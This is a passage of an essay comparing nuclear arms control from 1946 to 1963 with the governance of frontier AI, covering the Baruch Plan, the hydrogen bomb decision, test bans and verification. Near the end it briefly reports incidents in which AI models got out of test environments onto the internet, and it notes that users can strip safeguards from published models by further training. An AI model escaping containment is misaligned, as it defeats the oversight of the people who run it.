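Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch opened his speech to the Commission on 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), by saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." He had refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report, and the version he presented was tougher.

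The largest change concerned punishment. The consultants' scheme relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate penalties, according to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which could include an atomic attack. He also wanted to stop any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council from vetoing decisions on atomic matters. The Soviet Union could count on very few votes in the United Nations, so the veto was its main protection there.

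Critics on Baruch's own side thought the veto was the wrong thing to fight over. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse anyway. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote that the other signatories would then be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, regardless of any veto. They were probably right, since the United States could have tried to punish the Soviet Union despite a veto, and doing so would have been dangerous even with the UN's approval. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was vital, which left him little room to drop it.

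Baruch also wanted to begin with a survey of raw materials, including the Soviet Union's. Wallace objected that Moscow had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Under the plan, Moscow would have had to reveal both before the United States gave up anything. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since Washington could have learned what it wanted and then gone no further.

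Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Authority takes over raw materials | Survey of raw materials | Ban on making or using atomic weapons |
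| American bombs | Given up at a late stage, with no date | Given up after controls are working | Destroyed within three months |
| Mines and plants | Authority owns everything dangerous | Authority owns or manages the most dangerous plants, while private firms mine and refine | Governments keep them |
| Response to a breach | Early warning, so that other states can act | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws, and the veto stays |

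Gromyko's plan included a committee to make sure countries kept the agreement, but it would have worked under the Security Council, where Moscow could block action. The United States would have given up its bombs in exchange for a promise it could not reliably check.

### From the vote to the deadlock

In the autumn the Soviet position seemed to soften. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, examines cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 29 October Molotov denounced Baruch's plan at the General Assembly as a way to keep the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might answer with "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else". The Americans replied that Molotov's own proposals contained nothing about international control. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to add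 permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later.

The concession was at least partly about appearances. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, had complained to Moscow that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

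At the end of December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. This result amounted to a defeat for the plan, because it still had to pass the Security Council, where Moscow could veto it. The Energy Department history from OSTI describes the plan as a "dead letter" by early 1947.

The talks continued without much hope. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed regular inspections of declared plants and special investigations of suspected breaches, but it still rejected international ownership. The Commission reported an impasse in May 1948 and recommended suspending its work. That autumn Moscow made its largest concession on timing, proposing that the ban and the control system take effect simultaneously. The General Assembly still endorsed the majority's plan in November. Under a draft directive from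 that month, in Holloway's collection, the Soviet delegation was to treat proposed national quotas for atomic production as useless without a ban on the weapons.

### What kept them apart

Disagreement over the order of steps is the explanation that fits the documents most directly. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States should go on making bombs during most of the transition. Americans feared disarming while the Soviet Union kept a much larger army in Europe. Both concerns were reasonable, because any order left one side exposed. This is Jervis's problem of how much a state loses if it trusts a rival that then cheats. The United States would have faced the Soviet army without its main deterrent, and the Soviet Union would have revealed its mines and laboratories to the only country that could attack them with atomic bombs.

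Timing was one obstacle. Another was that the two governments still disagreed about what control meant, which is partly why the Soviet offer of 1948 led nowhere. American officials wanted international ownership, or at least access to any suspicious place. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union, both because he ran a police state that hid a great deal from outsiders and for military reasons. Inspectors' reports could have helped American bombers find their targets, and several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to Moscow like a threat to its existence.

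The Soviet bomb programme was an even bigger obstacle. Stalin made it a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. He had spies in the Manhattan Project, so he knew that the weapon worked and a good deal about how to build it. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either. A diplomat's recollection after so long is not conclusive, especially when it blames nobody in particular for the failure, but it is consistent with what Stalin did. The programme continued at full speed during the negotiations, and he seems to have thought that he could catch up or rely on his army in the meantime.

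American reluctance also contributed to the failure. Almost no one in Washington realised how small the American arsenal was. In January 1946 the United States had about seven bombs, while one group of war planners assumed that it had 196. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the true number in 1947. Officials also overestimated how long the monopoly would last. Groves doubted that the Soviet Union had enough good uranium, and a popular Washington joke was that the Russians couldn't deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. People who expected to stay ahead for a decade or more had little reason to make a painful bargain. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the administration had given up on international control and, like Moscow, was negotiating for propaganda.

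Baruch's demands on the veto and the survey, which his critics often blame, probably did not cause the Soviet refusal, though they made it easier to justify. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also required foreigners to own and run mines on Soviet soil and allowed the United States to keep its bombs until late in the process. Skobel'tsyn expected any international authority to be American in practice.

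### Could any version have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had enough separate causes to happen even if some had been absent. They find that policymaking was muddled. Nobody was clearly in charge of atomic policy in late 1945, and many of the scientists who supported international control spent their time on the law governing atomic energy within the United States. Truman picked Baruch largely to please Congress. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have produced an agreement.

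They think international control would have required a very different world. For example, Stalin might have died in the autumn of 1945 and left more accommodating successors. The United States and the Soviet Union might have been evenly matched in both armies and atomic weapons, so that equal concessions would have meant about the same loss for each. They might have had fewer quarrels over Europe and Asia, or leaders who worried far more about where an arms race would lead.

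The attempt to control the atom was a single case, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, and much less has been written about the Soviet side than the American one. We can therefore learn little from the outcome alone about the chances of controlling another technology. They put more weight on how people behaved during the attempt. Proposals that would normally sound utopian became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, and even hard-headed officials supported them for a while. But some of that support depended on the other side making all the important concessions, and it disappeared when the other side did not make them.

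The most promising missed chance may have been an approach to Stalin before August 1945, as Bohr wanted, or just after it, as Stimson wanted. Stalin had not yet committed major resources to a bomb when Bohr made his appeal, and an American offer would at least have tested his willingness to cooperate before relations soured. There are reasons to doubt that either approach would have worked. Soviet intelligence already knew of the project, so Stalin would have learned little from disclosure except that his allies were willing to admit it. Under Stimson's freeze, he would have had to stop work on a bomb while the United States still had the only bombs and the knowledge to make more.

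Even if Stalin had accepted a freeze, Washington could not have confirmed that he was keeping to it. American intelligence knew so little about the Soviet programme that the test of August 1949 surprised most analysts and military planners. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report offered a better chance of detecting a breach, but its plan required putting foreign engineers in Soviet mines, and Holloway's evidence gives little reason to think Stalin would have let them in.

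## What did arms control achieve between the first Soviet bomb and the 1963 test ban?

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere except underground. The treaty was the main binding limit on nuclear weapons to come out of fourteen years of argument. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the arsenals kept growing. At the start of that period, the United States had to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb on the grounds that the Soviet Union would build one anyway.

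### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Most American atomic scientists had expected it at about that time, according to the physicist Herbert York in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). A few scientists and politicians wanted to respond by developing the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". An ordinary atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting uranium or plutonium atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen whose atoms release energy when they fuse. Adding more deuterium makes the explosion bigger, with no natural limit.

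The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, consulted its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. In its report of 30 October, the committee gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, but none of the eight members present supported a crash programme (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They expected the weapon to devastate hundreds of square miles, so it would be useful mainly for killing civilians. Six of them wrote that it "should never be produced".

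These six also answered the race argument. They wrote that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building a hydrogen bomb, and that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The same report recommended more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield, so the six were not against nuclear weapons in general.

The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite all nations to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors. The whole committee agreed that nobody could be confident of a design without exploding it, and Fermi and Rabi expected other countries to detect a test.

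The scientists' views were less fixed than they may appear. Galison and Bernstein (1989) found in *In Any Light* that Oppenheimer had endorsed work on the Super until the Soviet test, and that Fermi reluctantly concluded that the United States would have to build it if the Soviets did.

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against building the hydrogen bomb, as its chairman reported to President Truman (Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a "Super" Bomb*). Henry Smyth, one of the three, pointed out that a decision not to build was easier to reverse than one to go ahead. The two dissenters, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, proposed approaching Moscow secretly about controls and building the bomb if that failed, but Truman did not make the secret approach.

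Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee, wrote the fullest reply to the scientists in *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*. The warning Jervis quotes about letting "the Russians get the super first" comes from this letter. McMahon accused the Super's opponents of contradicting themselves. If it would add little to existing weapons, they had no reason to single it out, and if it was in a class of its own, it would surely matter in a war. He dismissed the proposed promise as "a mere paper pledge", because a country could make tritium, another ingredient, in small reactors that inspectors would struggle to find. He also saw little use in detecting a Soviet test if the United States was by then too far behind to catch up.

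The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and said American restraint would not stop others from developing it. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, doubted that the Kremlin would believe an American renunciation. He added that a "government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds.

Both sides thought the Soviet Union might build the bomb. They disagreed about how much it would hurt the United States if the Soviets built it and the Americans chose not to. Jervis's security dilemma depends on that question.

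Truman asked three officials to advise him on the hydrogen bomb, but he had already decided when they came to see him on 31 January 1950. According to an account published by Oxford University Press, he asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?" and the meeting lasted seven minutes. His public announcement, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), said that work on all atomic weapons would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

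Officials described this first step as finding out whether the bomb was feasible. The strategy review that Truman ordered the same day, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, quotes them asking whether such a programme "prejudges the more fundamental decisions", such as whether to stockpile the weapon. The programme largely did prejudge those decisions. Foster's *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* notes that Truman's directive had engineers start on the weapon's casing and the means of carrying it at the same time. In March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to the New York Review of Books.

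### Would Stalin have held back too?

Americans in 1950 could only guess what the Soviet Union was doing. Since the Cold War ended, historians have been able to use Russian archives and the memories of people who worked on the Soviet bombs (Holloway, *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*). Smirnov and Zubok, in a bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (CWIHP), date the start of work on the first Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1948. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014), the programme became a high priority after the atomic test of August 1949, and the spy Klaus Fuchs had been passing on American ideas for years.

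Stalin therefore did not need Truman's announcement to start. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who contributed most to the Soviet design, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have carried on either way. McMahon was almost certainly right about Soviet intentions.

But York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, argued that the United States could have held back safely even if the Soviet Union did not. He compared what happened with two alternatives in which only the United States held back.

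| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American superbomb test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

York used "superbomb" to mean a bomb design that could be scaled up almost without limit. The Soviet device of August 1953 did not meet that definition. It exploded with the force of 400,000 tons of TNT, 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb, but its layered design could not be made much larger, as Physics Today's *the secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* explains. The United States tested an ordinary atomic bomb of 500,000 tons in November 1952, and York assumed that it would have done so anyway. The Soviet test would therefore have alerted Washington without leaving the United States behind, and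 an American crash programme starting then would have had better computers than the 1950 programme had.

York expected the Soviet Union to take longer in the likelier case because it would not have seen the American test of 1952, which proved that a much better design existed. He thought Soviet scientists might also have learned something from the test's fallout. Several of them later denied this, and Goncharov, who worked on the Soviet project from 1952, wrote that it overcame a four-year American head start by 1955. York may therefore have overestimated the delay.

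But York's worst case does not depend on any delay. A lead of a few months in testing would have meant little, because building a large number of bombs takes years and the United States had more capacity to make them. American restraint would therefore probably have done the United States little harm, though it might not have achieved much either. York's best hope was that the superbomb would arrive late enough for Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev to deal with it, since they were more interested in limits than Truman and Stalin. He gave this much less than an even chance.

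### The test standstill of 1952

Oppenheimer had another chance to argue for restraint in 1952, as chairman of a State Department panel on disarmament. The panel suggested that the United States postpone its first hydrogen bomb test and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test one. Such an agreement would let laboratories continue their research, and it would need no inspectors on Soviet soil, because a country could hardly hide an explosion equivalent to several million tons of TNT.

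This answered McMahon's worry about being too far behind to react. The American device, called Mike, was nearly ready, so the United States could have tested it soon after a Soviet breach. The American lead also made the offer less attractive to Moscow, which would have locked in its weaker position by accepting. Washington never proposed the idea to Stalin, so nobody knows how he would have responded.

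Defence officials feared that a delay would help the Soviets catch up, and Truman let the test go ahead on 1 November 1952, three days before the presidential election. The test device, Mike, weighed about 80 tons and no aircraft could have dropped it, but it released the energy of about 10 million tons of TNT. Oppenheimer's career as a government adviser ended in 1954, when the government treated his opposition to the hydrogen bomb as part of the case against him (von Hippel, 2024, *Not just Oppenheimer*).

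### Two gaps that did not exist

The race for the hydrogen bomb was real, but Americans later spent several years trying to catch up in bombers and missiles when they were already ahead in both. At a Moscow air show in 1955, Soviet commanders flew the same few heavy bombers past the stands more than once. American analysts, already worried about Soviet production, raised their forecasts. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, fear of a "missile gap" replaced fear of a "bomber gap".

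| | American forecast | What the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | As many as 800 by 1960 (forecast of 1956) | Fewer than 200 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 500 by 1961 or 1962 (forecast of 1958) | About four operational launch pads in late 1961 |

The United States had more than 1,500 strategic bombers in 1960. In late 1961 it had dozens of intercontinental missiles and at least 80 other missiles in submarines.

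The forecasts were wrong because analysts estimated what Soviet factories could produce if Moscow made the effort, and assumed that it would. The US Air Force, which wanted money for its own bombers and missiles, usually gave the highest figures. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about missiles he did not have. In 1957 the Gaither Report, by a panel advising Eisenhower, warned of a coming Soviet lead in missiles. A speaker at a congressional hearing in the mid-1970s said the report had "invented the first missile gap".

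Some officials knew at the time that the United States was ahead. Thomas Gates, Eisenhower's last defence secretary, told the Secretary of State in *Letter From Gates to Herter* that American capability to deliver nuclear weapons was "substantially in excess" of the Soviet Union's. John F. Kennedy still campaigned in 1960 on the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in missiles.

Photographs ended both scares. American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956 and found far fewer bombers than expected, and satellite images showed the same for missiles in 1961. But poor information did not always make the rival look stronger than it was, since American intelligence had underestimated Soviet progress toward the first Soviet atomic bomb.

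### Atoms for Peace, the Soviet offer and Open Skies

Neither government would now accept anything like the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have run the dangerous nuclear industries. In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed a far smaller plan, "Atoms for Peace", to the United Nations. Governments would give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for electricity, medicine and farming. Each contribution would leave a little less for weapons, and governments could start small without first agreeing to inspections across their whole territory.

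Molotov objected that spreading civilian reactors would spread the means of making bombs. India proved him right in 1974, when its first nuclear explosion used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957, after both superpowers had helped to draft its statute. It never became the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower described. Its lasting job was checking that countries did not divert civilian material to weapons, and at first it could check only where a government had agreed. It had no power over American or Soviet weapons, but it gave countries an inspection service they could later extend, which the negotiators of 1946 had not managed to create.

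In its own surprising move on 10 May 1955, the Soviet Union accepted Western figures for the maximum size of each great power's armed forces and proposed a halt to nuclear tests, with a ban on nuclear weapons in later stages. Foreign observers would watch ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields for signs of a surprise attack. The Soviet Union also acknowledged in the proposal that a government could now hide nuclear material from any inspectors. A few inspectors could not search every building in a large country for bombs that had already left the factory.

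The French delegate said that the Soviet offer looked too good to be true. But the Americans, too, had concluded that bombs could be hidden from inspectors, and they doubted that a ban could work. In September they put all their earlier disarmament proposals on hold, including some that Moscow had just accepted. The Soviet offer may have been partly propaganda, since the inspection posts it proposed would have given inspectors no general right to search, but the Americans did not negotiate long enough to find out.

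The Americans preferred to start with information. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower proposed what became known as Open Skies, in which the two countries would exchange plans of their military bases and let each other photograph them from the air. This was meant to make a surprise attack harder to prepare without limiting any weapons. Khrushchev called it spying. The exchange would have favored the United States, because anyone could already learn a great deal about it from newspapers and maps, while secrecy protected the Soviet Union and hid its weakness. The U-2 flights that began a year later gave the Americans some of the same pictures without Soviet permission.

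### The Conference of Experts

Fallout gave governments a reason to single out testing. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Pacific. The General Advisory Committee recorded in its minutes a yield of 14 million tons of TNT, against a forecast of 2 to 8 million, and said that the fallout raised very serious problems. The fallout poisoned Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, soon called for a halt to tests.

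In the summer of 1958, scientists from four Western and four Communist countries met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could verify such a halt. Tests in the air leave radioactive debris that aircraft can collect, and sound waves from underwater tests travel far. Underground tests are harder to identify because they leave mainly a tremor. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so scientists can sometimes tell them apart using instruments placed around the source. With small tremors, the first movement may be too faint to read.

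The experts recommended 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about 30 staff, and about ten on ships. They thought this network could identify the cause of most tremors as strong as an underground explosion equal to 5,000 tons of TNT, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. It would leave 20 to 100 tremors of that size unexplained each year, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. Soviet scientists had agreed in principle to foreign-linked posts on Soviet soil, which Stalin would not have allowed.

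The agreement did not last. American underground tests that autumn produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so the same network would work well only for explosions above about 20,000 tons. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that a country could muffle a secret test by setting it off in a huge cavern. Digging the cavern would have been expensive and hard to hide, but the possibility gave opponents of a ban a strong argument. Soviet officials suspected that the Americans were using science to get out of an agreement.

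### Three years without tests

The three nuclear powers stopped testing anyway, without a treaty, a network of posts or inspection. The Soviet Union had announced a suspension in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, and the United States and Britain stopped at the end of October, after finishing theirs. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests at the start of November and then stopped too.

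Early in 1958, the Ad Hoc Working Group, made up of U.S. officials and scientists, examined a halt to nuclear testing but could not agree on whether it would be a net military advantage to the United States. The group warned that weapons laboratories would suffer if their staff thought the halt was permanent.

The talks came closest to success in early 1960, when both sides discussed a ban on all tests except small underground ones. They lost momentum in May, after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 and a summit in Paris collapsed. Eisenhower had already announced that the United States was free to test again, though it would give notice first. France, which had no part in the moratorium, had tested its first bomb in February.

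On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It started two days later and had set off more than 50 nuclear explosions by early November, including the largest ever, equivalent to about 50 million tons of TNT. The series must have taken months to prepare, while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating a ban. An American *Special National Intelligence Estimate* written after the 1958 tests had listed very large bombs among the weapons that the Soviet Union might want to test. Washington therefore knew of a motive for more tests, but could not tell from it when they would start.

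The Soviet Union broke no treaty, since each side had only announced its own policy. The United States resumed underground testing within weeks. The military also wanted atmospheric tests. Lemnitzer called for them in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to President Kennedy, February 16* and objected to "self-imposed restrictions". Kennedy resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962.

The moratorium had kept the three powers from testing for almost three years. Outsiders could detect a large test but not the preparations for it, so a country that prepared in secret could gain a lead of several months.

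### Three inspections or seven

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders a reason to try again. By early 1963 the visible disagreement over a complete ban had narrowed to the number of inspections per year. Khrushchev offered three, while Washington wanted seven, down from an earlier request for twenty. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach about AI, Daley (2026) argues that both numbers were political judgements of how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from seismology. Inspections reassured one side but could also help it spy on the other.

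A hypothetical example shows how the number of inspections affected the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose the Soviet Union had 50 unexplained tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors picked sites at random. Three visits would catch at least one test about 28% of the time, and seven would about 55% of the time. With only one secret test, the chances would be 6% and 14%. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but even seven visits could not guarantee catching a secret test.

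A few small, hidden underground tests would hardly have changed the balance between countries with thousands of nuclear weapons. But many senators wanted to be nearly certain of detecting secret tests, and Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Khrushchev thought American officials had led him to believe that three inspections would be enough, and he felt cheated when they asked for more. The two sides had also not settled how large an area inspectors could search or who would go with them, so a compromise of five inspections might not have produced a treaty.

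In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow set aside the question of underground tests and agreed on the rest of the Limited Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks. The treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground as long as no debris leaves the country. Each party uses its own instruments to check compliance, without inspectors. Fermi and Rabi had suggested this kind of check in 1949, with each country watching for others' tests from outside. A party can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are in danger.

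### Why a limited deal was possible

In 1946 any agreement would have left one country much worse off if the other cheated. By 1963 both had large arsenals and neither had to give them up, so cheating would have done far less harm. The treaty banned tests that instruments outside the country could detect, so the Soviet Union did not have to admit the foreign inspectors it feared. These two changes explain the form of the deal better than any growth in trust does.

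They do not explain the timing of the 1963 ban, because Eisenhower had suggested an atmospheric ban in 1959 and Khrushchev had refused it. By 1963, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the public was angrier about fallout. The Soviet Union had also split with China, which was close to its first bomb, and both superpowers hoped a test ban would slow newer nuclear programs. China and France refused to sign and later tested in the atmosphere.

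The treaty cut fallout sharply, and the three original parties stopped testing in the atmosphere. It did not limit the number of weapons or how countries could deliver them. The Soviet Union had roughly 4,000 nuclear warheads when it signed the treaty in 1963 and about ten times as many by the mid-1980s. Kennedy secured the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising a vigorous underground testing programme, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The Joint Chiefs were soon considering how to develop a very large new bomb without testing it in the atmosphere. In the late 1970s the Special Coordination Committee, a group of senior American officials, was still studying how to verify a complete test ban.

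## Which parts of the nuclear comparison hold for AI?

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons draw opposite conclusions from the same history. Some use it to justify racing. The US Energy Department wrote in a post, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN." Others use it to justify control. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, Ferguson (2026) called for the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both pointed to the IAEA as a model institution. The comparison can also be used to argue against any accord. A paper from NIPP (2026), an American defence research institute, predicts that China would break limits on AI as, it argues, the Soviet Union broke limits on nuclear weapons.

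The Manhattan Project is an odd example to cite in favour of an AI race. The physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany might be building a bomb, and in August 1939 he wrote the warning to Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. American officials couldn't be sure of this, so their fear was reasonable, but for most of the project they were racing a country that had dropped out. Einstein later called signing the letter his biggest regret (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026).

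### How researchers use the comparison

Researchers tend to use nuclear history more cautiously than politicians do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that study this history for lessons on governing AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for papers and reports in English, then followed up their references. The works cover the early years of the bomb, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

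Most scholars who discuss competition agree that AI development as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, though its military uses could start one. Many consider the IAEA as a model, but most also stress its weaknesses, including its difficulty enforcing its rules. Scholars who write about domestic safety are more optimistic. Nuclear power and aviation already have working systems for reporting accidents, and nuclear regulators can require an operator to show that a risk is below a set level.

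The review is better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of whether it is sound. Hatz included only works that engaged closely with a nuclear case and made recommendations about AI. Someone who thinks the comparison is worthless would rarely write such a paper.

### One feature at a time

The two technologies are alike in some ways that matter for an accord and very different in others.

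| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Effect on an AI accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | Easier, but less so over time |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own material | A trained model is a file | Harder |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies | Harder |
| Civilian use | Mainly power and medicine | Nearly every industry | Harder |
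| Visibility of the product | Outsiders can detect tests and photograph missiles | Outsiders can't see an unreleased model | Harder |
| Speed of change | Years | Months | Harder |
| Memory of disaster | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No mass deaths so far | Harder |
| End state | Rough parity after a short monopoly | Unknown | Easier if parity, harder if monopoly |

The comparison works best for chips. Training a frontier model currently requires a large number of advanced chips, much as making a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) puts the combined American and Chinese share of the world's supply of computing power for AI at more than two-thirds. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the best chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

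Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay for AI Frontiers, object that chips are much harder to control than uranium. Smugglers have already moved large numbers of them to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Better algorithms would be the biggest problem for a cap on training compute. A bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium for physical reasons, so a treaty limit set in kilograms can stay useful for decades. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would then take about 6 × 10^25 in four years, and a cap fixed at 10^27 would allow much more capable models. The two governments would have to keep lowering the cap and could quarrel each time.

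Copying is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear weapons. Soviet spies learned much about the design of the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories to make the plutonium. Someone who steals a trained model needs only enough chips to run it. Klyman and Piliero point out that when a company publishes a model, users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further on dangerous data. An accord could restrict future models but could not recall the ones people had already downloaded.

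Private ownership of AI means a government would have to control its own companies before it could keep a promise to another government. Klyman and Piliero counted 51 notable models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. In Gibbons's comparison, the American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but Congress can impeach a president and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while the head of an AI company who decides to release a dangerous model answers mainly to investors. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules.

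This makes an accord harder but not impossible. The White House stopped two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Klyman and Piliero suggest copying the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space.

AI has so many civilian uses that limiting it would sacrifice more benefits than limiting nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, according to Horowitz and Kahn, while AI is useful in almost every industry. Klyman and Piliero argue that there is a hard line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology, but not of AI. The same AI model might help a chemist find a medicine and a terrorist make a nerve agent.

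The line between civilian and military nuclear technology was less clear than it is sometimes described, as the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants found in 1946. Governments had to draw it themselves, through rules about which plants a country may run. They could draw one for AI by limiting the size of training runs, whatever the model is for, but such a limit would block useful models as well as dangerous ones.

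In 1963, negotiators banned only the nuclear tests that each side could detect from outside. Training a better AI model produces no tremor or radioactive debris. AI is easier to observe in one respect, because anyone can test a model after its release, while American analysts in the 1950s had to guess at Soviet missiles. But a government that feared being overtaken would worry most about its rival's unreleased models.

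Slow diplomacy has trouble keeping up with fast technical progress. Five years passed between the scientists' conference on detecting nuclear tests and the treaty of 1963, and a definition of frontier AI would go out of date several times in that period. Klyman and Piliero recommend agreements on behaviour, such as the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, because rules about how ships manoeuvre stay useful when the ships change. This reasoning favours incident notification over a cap, because a cap has to define what it limits.

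### Does AI need its own Hiroshima?

Many critics of the comparison stress that AI has not yet had a disaster like Hiroshima. Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, nuclear specialists at the Carnegie Endowment, made this argument in a September 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, which Minval published in Russian. They cite reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that models had got out of test environments and onto the internet. These incidents alarmed Washington, but they did no large-scale harm and were remote from most people's lives. Panda and LaRoche doubt that such incidents can create the lasting political pressure that a system of oversight needs.

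They are probably right about public pressure, but the nuclear record suggests that a disaster isn't enough either. The plans for international control failed while everyone still remembered Hiroshima, and the test ban took 18 years and a new crisis.

AI may also never cause a single disaster that everyone recognises. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's security research centre CISAC, compares the danger less to nuclear explosions than to nuclear winter, the slow spread of cold and famine after a nuclear war. If the harm builds up gradually, governments may find it easy to put off a decision.

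### Parity or monopoly

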